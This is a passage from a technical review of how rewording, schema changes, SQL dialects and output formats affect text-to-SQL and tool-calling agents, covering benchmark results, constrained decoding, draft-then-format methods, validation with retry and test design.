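SELECT DISTINCT airlines.name
FROM airlines JOIN flights ON flights.airline_id = airlines.id
WHERE flights.destination = 'Oslo'
  AND strftime('%Y', flights.departure) = '2026'
```

It returns Fjordair. Suppose the user instead asks "Which airlines flew to the city of Oslo in 2026?" The meaning is the same, but "city" has replaced "destination", and `city` is a column in the other table. A model that matches the word to the column name may filter on `airlines.city = 'Oslo'`. That query is valid and returns Northline, which flew only to Paris.

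A change of notation can have the opposite effect, so that a query with the right logic doesn't run. Database systems use different dialects of SQL, and Perlitz, Venezian and colleagues (2026), in *PolySQL*, list four ways to extract the year from a date:

| Dialect | Year of departure |
|---|---|
| SQLite | `strftime('%Y', departure)` |
| PostgreSQL | `EXTRACT(YEAR FROM departure)` |
| MySQL | `YEAR(departure)` |
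| ClickHouse | `toYear(departure)` |

PostgreSQL has no `strftime` function, so it would reject the query above. A valid query can also fail because of its JSON wrapper. JSON doesn't allow a literal line break inside a string, so if the model copies the four lines into a `query` field without writing each break as `\n`, the parser rejects the object and the query never reaches the database.

### Why valid SQL can still be wrong

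An answer can move from JSON to Markdown without changing its meaning, but the notation of a SQL query determines which rows it selects, so replacing `=` with `!=` changes the result. A syntax check can therefore catch some content errors. *Beam Search, Self-Consistency, and the Limits of Inference-Time Scaling for Grammar-Constrained Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a grammar that permits only the tables and columns in the database. It would block an invented column such as `arrival_city`, but not `airlines.city`, which exists but is the wrong choice.

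In an example from a related task in *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers* (2021), GPT-3 was asked for meetings that Alice does not attend and produced a valid expression for meetings that she does attend. Linking errors were the largest group of failures that Mitra, Tao and colleagues (2026) audited on two benchmarks in *GRIPS*. Making the links explicit before writing the SQL raised accuracy by 11.8 points on average, but adding still more information did not consistently help.

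### Execution accuracy

Many different queries can answer the same question, so researchers usually run the model's query and a reference query and compare the results. Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the results match. If *q<sub>i</sub>* is the model's query, *q<sub>i</sub>*\* the reference and *E*(*q*, *D*) the result of running *q* on database *D*, then

$$\text{execution accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[E(q_i,D_i)=E(q_i^*,D_i)\right].$$

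A wrong query can pass by accident. In the example, deleting the condition on the year still returns Fjordair, because the only flight to Oslo was in 2026. Adding a Northline flight to Oslo in 2025 would expose the error. Deleting `DISTINCT`, which removes repeated rows, changes the result only if Fjordair has a second flight to Oslo that year. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) reports a real case in which a query without a necessary `DISTINCT` passed because the test database had no duplicates.

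Some scorers cannot detect that error on any database, because they ignore duplicates and row order. *UniQL* (Gao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) keeps duplicates, and also checks row order when the question requires a particular order. Running the queries on several versions of each database helps too. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) describes test suites that add at least four versions, while *SpotIt* (2025) searches for a database on which the two queries return different results. Without such checks, a paraphrase that makes a model drop a condition may appear harmless.

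### Early robustness tests

Much of this research starts from Spider, a 2018 benchmark whose questions often repeat the names of the columns they need. *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution* (2021) replaced those words with synonyms to create Spider-Syn. One model's exact-match score fell from 69.7% to 48.2%. Exact match compares the clauses of the model's query with those of a reference query, so it can mark a correct alternative as wrong.

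Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dr.Spider*, changed databases, questions and queries separately. Their three kinds of database change included renaming columns and storing an age instead of a year of birth. Nine kinds of paraphrase changed the questions. Five other changes altered the meaning slightly, for example from the 3 youngest winners to the 8 youngest, to test whether models noticed. The table gives average execution accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter T5 model trained on Spider, with and without a constrained decoder called Picard:

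| What changed | T5 alone | T5 with Picard |
|---|---|---|
| Database | 73.5% → 47.0% | 78.9% → 55.0% |
| Wording of the question | 70.3% → 58.9% | 76.0% → 65.0% |
| Meaning of the question and query | 71.7% → 69.6% | 76.3% → 74.0% |

Picard raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the original questions and 6.1 on the paraphrases, so its benefit hardly depended on the wording. It helped more when the databases were changed, adding 8.0 points compared with 5.4 before the change, perhaps because it blocked invalid column names. However, the model wrote SQL both with and without Picard, so this comparison doesn't test paraphrase against output format.

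Chang and colleagues also compared two models that process the question in the same way but build the query in opposite directions. SmBoP, which starts with columns and values, was more robust to database changes, while GraPPa, which starts with the overall structure, was more robust to paraphrase. This suggests that the two kinds of robustness can depend on different parts of a model's design. However, renaming a column changes the model's input as well as its required output, so a database change is not purely a format change.

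Paraphrasing these questions faithfully is hard. When crowd workers rewrote 100 questions five times each without seeing the full database structure, only 270 of the 500 versions kept the meaning. One version that the researchers print as a valid example changes "Find all airlines that have at least 10 flights" into a request for the number of airlines. A language model wrote the final test questions and experts reviewed them, but a few such errors could remain.

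### Paraphrase and schema changes in newer models

Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, took 1,000 Spider examples and had each model write ten new questions from every reference query. The model then had to turn its own questions back into SQL:

| Model | Original questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.5% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 66.9% |
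| GPT-4o mini | 77.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 42.5% |

These losses probably overstate the effect of paraphrase. One original question asks for each continent's ID, name and number of countries, but its paraphrase asks "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?" A sensible query could omit the ID and score zero. Safarzadeh and colleagues used a similarity score to check that meaning was preserved, which can easily miss an omitted column. Llama 3.1 8B may have lost the most partly because it wrote the worst questions.

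The effects were much smaller on BIRD, a benchmark with larger databases. Llama 3.3 70B lost 4.3 points on queries with one join, gained 1.8 on those with two and barely changed on those with none. The new questions also produced fewer errors in choosing tables and columns, probably because the models could see the column names when they wrote them. The experiment therefore mostly doesn't test cases like "city", where the user's word doesn't match the right column.

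Changing a database's structure can cause more errors than renaming its tables or columns. In one set of results from *EvoSchema* (2026), the F1 score for choosing the right tables was 89.8 on the original databases, 88.8 with renamed tables and 85.3 with renamed columns. Adding tables lowered it to 57.9. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's agents made similar mistakes when given extra functions.

### The same question in different dialects

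Perlitz and colleagues gave 16 models 300 questions in six dialects, with short syntax guidelines for each. Gao and colleagues gave 13 models 1,534 BIRD questions in 16 dialects. These are average accuracies, calculated from the scores of the individual models in the case of *PolySQL*:

| Dialect | Perlitz and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 48.8% | 46.6% |
| MySQL | 37.8% | 46.6% |
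| PostgreSQL | 37.6% | 43.2% |
| ClickHouse | 37.0% | 43.5% |

The large advantage for SQLite in one study almost disappears in the other. Differences in scoring may explain part of this. Gao and colleagues had a reference query for every dialect and ran it on the same system as the model's query. Perlitz and colleagues ran the reference query only in SQLite and compared its result with that of the model's query on another system. They adjusted for differences in how systems present numbers and dates, but any remaining mismatch would lower the scores for every dialect except SQLite. The studies also used different questions and models, which may have contributed.

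Some of the accuracy loss between SQL dialects is probably real, especially for specialised models. In *ExeSQL* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on Spider fell from 71.2% in SQLite to 54.6% in PostgreSQL, while CodeS, a smaller model specialised in SQL, fell from 77.9% to 24.8%.

The effect of changing SQL dialect also varies by model. In Gao and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.8% in SQLite but 34.3% in Oracle's dialect, whereas GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in SQLite and 60.6% in Oracle's. Of the questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly in SQLite, only 33.7% were also correct in all 15 other dialects. This is a strict standard. If each answer had an independent 93% chance of staying correct in each other dialect, about the same share would be correct in all 15.

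Perlitz and colleagues also examined queries that were right in SQLite but wrong in other dialects. They attribute 61% of these failures to faulty logic, such as wrong filters or joins, and only 8% to dialect syntax, and conclude that a change of dialect affects a model's reasoning. The evidence for this is weak. They used a language model to classify the errors and told it to count a type mismatch, such as adding 7 to a date, as a logic error even if the database reports a syntax error. Some of the queries might also have failed on a second attempt in SQLite with slightly different instructions. Without testing this, one can't tell how many of the logic errors came from the dialect.

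### When a grammar helps

Constrained decoding often helps when a model only has to translate a problem into a formal language and another program works out the answer. Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski (2025), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers*, tested 13 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The models translated logic questions and arithmetic problems into formulas for a solver. Here are four of the results, without and then with a grammar:

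| Model and task | Examples in prompt | Formulas that ran | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, logic | 0 | 7% → 60% | 2% → 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B, logic | 0 | 41% → 90% | 23% → 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 5 | 76% → 100% | 28% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, arithmetic | 5 | 96% → 99% | 56% → 36% |

Guessing could explain Gemma 2 2B's gain on logic questions. Each question has three possible answers (true, false or undecidable), and only 35% of the model's working formulas gave the right one, about the rate expected from guessing. The grammar made the formulas run, but they may have had little to do with the questions. Gemma 2 9B was right in 57% of the cases where its formulas ran. Guessing can't explain the gain in arithmetic.

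Raspanti and colleagues attribute the losses in larger models to the way masking distorts probabilities. This distortion can't fully explain Qwen's 20-point loss, because masking never makes a permitted answer less likely. The grammar probably ruled out some correct formulas, unless the two runs differed in another way.

The results for SQL are similar. *GRID* (Arjmandi, 2026) reports that a grammar raised accuracy on Spider by 13 points for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and by about 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter model. The work comes from a company, evolutionID, and needs independent confirmation. In *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026), a constrained decoder called SynCode scored below unconstrained models on Spider, while the paper's own method scored above them. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found gains for every model it tested after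 correcting SynCode's SQL grammar, so a faulty grammar may explain some of SynCode's losses.

A model's accuracy can depend on the spacing and letter case that the decoder forces on it. *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions* (2026) made models fill in fixed SQL templates. Putting the keywords in lower case or adding spaces sharply reduced the accuracy of CodeS and Llama models, although neither change affects what a query means. A more flexible grammar avoided the problem.

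Grammars look more useful here than in the JSON experiments, partly because execution accuracy is a form of strict scoring, so fixing a query's syntax can raise the score.

### Writing JSON instead of SQL

A model can also avoid writing SQL. In *SQLStructEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models put the tables, joins, filters and other parts of a query into JSON, which an ordinary program then converted into SQL. They report that this raised execution accuracy and made correct queries more alike in structure. This changed the task as well as the output format, because the program took over the final step of writing the query.

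Zhou and colleagues also found that paraphrasing a question or reordering the database's tables and columns could change the structure of the resulting query. The new query may still be correct. For example, a model asked to count singers might count rows when the question is worded one way and singer IDs when it is worded another way, and the totals will match unless an ID is missing.

No text-to-SQL study appears to have varied paraphrase and output format together. Zhou and colleagues describe their tests of JSON and of paraphrase as separate experiments. Testing the same original and reworded questions with both JSON and direct SQL output would show whether JSON makes a model more or less sensitive to wording.

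## How should an agent be built and tested for both kinds of change?

An agent that handles rewording well may still fail when the output format changes, so a developer has to test both. The tests should also show where each failure starts, because most remedies address only one kind.

In a crossed test of the travel assistant, a developer might write each of 500 requests in three ways and have the agent make its calls either in JSON or in Python. That makes six combinations, and running every task three times in each takes 9,000 runs. A few rules make the results easier to interpret:

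- Reword only the user's request, and keep the format instruction and tool descriptions the same. Have someone check that each version still asks for the same thing.
- Restore the flight database before every run.
- Run the combinations in random order, so that a change in the provider's service doesn't affect only one of them.
- Allow plenty of output tokens, and record any output that reaches the limit.
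- Include some requests that the agent should answer without a call.

Each run gets four scores: whether the call parses, whether it fits the schema, whether it has the right tool and argument values, and whether the simulated booking system ends up in the right state. The scorer should accept every reasonable value, since exact matching can count a harmless rewording as an error. Runs where the agent fails to make a necessary call need their own category, or they will look like parsing failures.

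### What one accuracy figure hides

Suppose two agents produce the results below, and every run includes a call. Each column gives the share of runs that pass that check and all earlier ones.

| Agent | Wording | Output format | Parses | Fits schema | Right tool and values | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | JSON | 99% | 98% | 86% | 84% |
| A | Reworded | JSON | 99% | 98% | 85% | 83% |
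| A | Original | Python | 78% | 77% | 67% | 65% |
| A | Reworded | Python | 77% | 76% | 66% | 64% |
| B | Original | JSON | 99% | 98% | 86% | 84% |
| B | Reworded | JSON | 99% | 98% | 67% | 65% |
| B | Original | Python | 98% | 97% | 85% | 83% |
| B | Reworded | Python | 98% | 97% | 66% | 64% |

Both agents complete 74% of tasks on average. But agent A loses 19 points when it has to write Python and only 1 when the request is reworded, while agent B's losses are the reverse.

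The other columns show where each agent fails. Many of agent A's Python calls don't parse, but 87% of those that fit the schema have the right content, about the same as in JSON. Agent B's calls nearly always parse, but after rewording only 68% of the valid ones have the right content. Constrained decoding could therefore help agent A, but it would do almost nothing for agent B.

The closest existing protocol is the one Rabanser and colleagues used for their robustness scores. They ran each task five times in its original form and also tested five paraphrases. Most of the 15 models scored near the maximum when the data or tool interfaces changed, but scores for paraphrase varied much more. They did not test the two changes together.

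They also measured how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task:

$$\text{consistency}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2,$$

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p̂<sub>t</sub>* is the share of successful runs on task *t*. A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. The measure is slightly generous with so few runs. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but over five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

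### How many tasks the test needs

Suppose a developer wants to detect a 5-point drop in completed tasks, and expects a change to turn 10% of tasks from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Call these shares *p<sub>b</sub>* and *p<sub>c</sub>*. For McNemar's test, the number of paired tasks is approximately

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_b+p_c}+0.84\sqrt{p_b+p_c-(p_b-p_c)^2}\right)^2}{(p_b-p_c)^2}.$$

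The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real drop of this size four times out of five. With the expected shares,

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.15}+0.84\sqrt{0.1475}\right)^2}{0.05^2}=\frac{(0.759+0.323)^2}{0.0025}\approx 470.$$

The number of tasks needed to detect a drop in performance depends heavily on how many results change in each direction. If 5% of tasks changed from success to failure and none changed from failure to success, about 155 tasks would be enough. If 20% changed to failure and 15% to success, the drop would still be 5 points, but detecting it would take about 1,100 tasks. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the changes due to chance, but 100 tasks run five times are not equivalent to 500 different tasks, because they cover fewer situations.

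The figure of 470 tasks is for one planned comparison. With six combinations, the developer might compare each of the other five with the original. Dividing the significance level by five, to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm, raises the requirement to about 700 tasks. Detecting a 5-point interaction between wording and format takes about 940 tasks if the format's effects under the two wordings vary independently.

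Many agent benchmarks are far smaller. Rabanser and colleagues used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. If the results changed on 15% of the 26 tasks, that would be about four tasks. Even if all four went from right to wrong, an exact McNemar's test would give p = 0.125.

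### The cost of each remedy

Suppose the agent's prompt has 2,000 tokens and its call has 50. Reasoning takes 300 tokens, an error message 50, a question to the user 20 and the user's reply 10. The table compares the costs:

| Remedy | Model calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2,000 | 50 | None |
| Constrained decoding | 1 | 2,000 | 50 | Checking each token |
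| Reasoning, then formatting in the same call | 1 | 2,000 | 350 | Writing 300 tokens |
| Reasoning, then formatting in a second call | 2 | 4,300 | 350 | Writing 300 tokens and starting a second call |
| Validation, with one retry | 2 | 4,100 | 100 | A second call, only after a failure |
| Asking the user | 2 | 4,030 | 70 | A second call and the wait for a reply |

An inference server that caches the prompt can avoid most of the work of reading it twice.

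### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents missing brackets and invented tool names, but it doesn't check whether the values are right. If the user wants to fly on Friday 9 October, a call with the date `2026-10-16` still fits the schema. Constrained decoding also doesn't help a model whose calls are already valid, as the function-calling test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* showed.

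In *Brief Is Better* (2026), constrained decoding eliminated invented function names, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose the wrong function 24.5% of the time and a 7-billion-parameter model 9.5%. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) reports similar failures with argument values. Every call matched the schema, but the scorer rejected some, for example because they omitted an optional argument that the model could have inferred.

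Enforcing a schema can also affect whether the agent calls a tool at all. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that an agent can't decline to use a tool if the grammar accepts only a list of tool names. Adding "None" to the list may not be enough. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), where the grammar included such an option, constrained decoding lowered a small model's reliability score from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the model called tools when none was suitable. On another test, it raised a larger model's accuracy at choosing tools from 49.5% to 78.1%.

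Enforcing a schema on the agent's replies can cause the opposite failure by preventing tool calls. Some open-weight models start a tool call with an XML-style tag, and *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains that a JSON grammar can block this tag. A developer can avoid this by enforcing the reply schema only after the agent has finished using its tools.

### Reasoning before formatting

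Two-pass generation and hidden reasoning recovered much of the accuracy that models lost to formatting. Two newer methods combine free-form reasoning with constrained decoding so the final output also has valid syntax.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, propose draft-conditioned constrained decoding:

1. The model answers the request freely. This answer is the draft.
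2. The system adds the draft to the prompt.
3. The model writes the final output under constrained decoding.

The grammar is the same as before, but the draft makes the permitted tokens more likely, so the mask interferes less. Reddy and colleagues measure the interference by adding up

$$\sum_t \log\frac{1}{Z_t},$$

where *Z<sub>t</sub>* is again the total probability of the permitted tokens at step *t*. If three required tokens at the start of a JSON object each have a probability of 0.1, they contribute 6.9 to the sum. If the draft raises each probability to 0.9, they contribute 0.3.

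The system can also write several drafts, format each one and keep the output with the lowest sum. But in tests with five drafts, majority voting scored higher, at 50.0% against 47.0% for one model and 39.4% against 35.2% for another. This makes sense because the sum measures how well a draft leads into the format, and a draft with a wrong answer can also lead into it well.

Reddy and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on three mathematics tests and a logic test. They counted an answer only if it was both correct and valid. Drafting first beat constrained decoding alone in all 24 comparisons and raised average accuracy from about 33% to 44%. These are some of the results on MATH-500:

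| Model | Free draft | Constrained decoding alone | Draft, then constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

For an agent, the most important limitation is that formatting rarely fixes a bad draft. The second step turned at most 3.3% of wrong drafts into correct answers, so an agent that misreads a reworded request will usually write a well-formed wrong call. The second step also lost 16% to 27% of the correct drafts, depending on the model. That is a lot for a step that mostly copies an answer, and some of the loss may be due to a scoring problem like the one Lee and colleagues found on the same test.

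Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the loss in accuracy to the decoder. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 70.8% when the prompt described the JSON schema and 47.6% when the decoder also enforced it. But in their main results, prompting alone scored only 47.0% when the output had to be valid as well as correct. If the two experiments used similar prompts, enforcement would make almost no difference to a program that rejects invalid output.

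The paper calls the added delay modest, citing Qwen2.5 7B, which took 13% longer than with constrained decoding alone. The three smaller models in the timing tests took 21% to 46% longer. Constrained decoding itself took 2 to 11 times as long as free generation in this set-up. Short drafts save time but may not help much. For Llama 3.1 8B, limiting drafts to 256 tokens gave a gain of 0.6 points, compared with 6.2 points for a limit of 1,024.

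*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents In-Writing, a method that uses a single call. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, which switches on constrained decoding for the final answer. At first an opening curly bracket could act as the trigger, but this sometimes cut the reasoning short and reduced accuracy on GSM8K by more than 30%. The researchers fixed this by having the system wait for the token that would normally end the response, then make the model add its answer in JSON.

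With this trigger, Llama-3-8B scored 77.9% on GSM8K, compared with 48.9% when the decoder enforced JSON from the start and 74.7% when a second, much larger model extracted the answer. Gemma-2-9B's three scores were within 3 points of each other. In-Writing's output always parsed, and the JSON added only 5 to 20 tokens.

The paper also reports gains of up to 27% over free-form answers, but these don't show better reasoning, because the reasoning was identical in both conditions. The free-form baseline counted an answer only if it followed a set phrase such as "answer is:". On one puzzle task, this baseline gave Llama a score of 1%, well below random guessing.

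A result from Reddy and colleagues suggests that a single call may not always be enough. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 63.2% on MATH-500 in free form and 51.2% when constrained decoding started after its reasoning. The score was 62.6% when a second model formatted a separate draft. In-Writing may avoid this loss because it starts constrained decoding only after the model has given its full answer.

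Neither method has results for function calls. *Brief Is Better* tested function calls and found that switching to constrained decoding can cause serious errors. In one experiment, the model had already begun its JSON call after 32 tokens of reasoning when the system forced it to start another. It still chose the right function but made mistakes in the arguments, which lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 19.5 points. The paper also reports that longer reasoning doesn't steadily improve function calls, so a developer should choose the reasoning length by testing the agent on its own tasks.

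### Validation with retry

A validator checks each call and sends any error back to the model, which then tries again. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) places the check before the tool runs, so bad calls don't fill the agent's context with error messages. Validation can also enforce rules that depend on several fields, which constrained decoding generally can't do. For example, it can require the return date to be later than the departure date.

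*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested validation with up to three retries per step on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. Each model answered questions in three steps, so a perfect run took three attempts. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 attempts and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96, so retries more than doubled the number of calls for Haiku. Verma did not test the providers' own schema enforcement, so we can't tell from these figures how many retries it would prevent.

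The most common failure was wrapping the JSON in a Markdown code block. A program can remove the wrapper without another model call, but only 48.0% of these outputs then passed validation. Most of the others had text that was too long for its field. The original error message included only the parsing problem, so a model that fixed it could fail again on length. Removing the wrapper automatically and reporting all remaining errors at once would probably be better, although Verma did not test this.

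Sometimes the schema is at fault. One of Verma's schemas required identifiers to start with a letter, and a model failed because it wrote `888_7th_avenue` for a street address. The schema didn't specify how to handle a name that starts with a number.

Database queries may need fewer retries. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) tested queries in Cypher, a language for databases that store networks of linked items. For most models, fewer than 13% of queries needed correction. Across all models, 80% of corrections took one round and the rest took two. At those rates, retries add fewer than 0.16 rounds per query on average.

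A well-formed call for the wrong flight passes validation, so it never triggers a retry. The agent may still notice the mistake if the tool returns something obviously irrelevant. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) simulated such feedback on BFCL tasks with misleading tools. The upper bound on success rose from 0.50 without a retry to 0.57 with one simple retry, and to 0.70 with two retries that included the feedback. However, a retry can't undo a payment or restore a deleted file.

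The way an agent receives an error also matters. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave open models errors that called for different responses. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary fault, change an invalid argument, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission. When a temporary error appeared only in the tool's output, five of the six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases.

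Woo and colleagues then kept the failed call in the conversation and added a new message describing the error and what to do next. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, this raised success after visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It brought no measurable gain on a second benchmark, which had only 24 tasks. They found that several popular agent frameworks offer automatic retries or error handling, but found no controlled evaluation of these features.

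Retries can cause harm when it isn't clear whether a call failed. If a booking request times out, the airline may have received it anyway, and repeating it could buy a second ticket. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that checking the outside system's state before retrying significantly reduced duplicate actions in every setting it tested.

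Retries also need a limit, because weaker agents can get stuck repeating the same call. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.55 tool calls per task and reached 23.4% accuracy, while GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls and reached 41.3%.

### Asking the user

If a user writes "Get me the cheapest Friday flight to Oslo", the agent may not know whether to search or to book. A validator would accept either call, and a draft would only record the agent's guess. The user can clarify in one reply, but the agent may have to wait seconds or hours for it.

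Asking is worthwhile when

$$P(\text{misreading})\times\text{cost of the mistake} > \text{cost of asking}.$$

If cancelling a mistaken booking costs 100 euros and answering a question takes time the user values at 1 euro, the agent should ask whenever it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong. It should usually run a search without asking, because the user can repeat it. The chance of a misreading is hard to estimate, since an agent can be confident and wrong.

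To test this, the developer can add some ambiguous requests to the crossed test, with a simulated user who answers questions. The scorer should give credit for asking about those requests and count unnecessary questions about clear ones. Comparing results across wordings would show whether an agent asks because the request is ambiguous or only because the phrasing is unusual.
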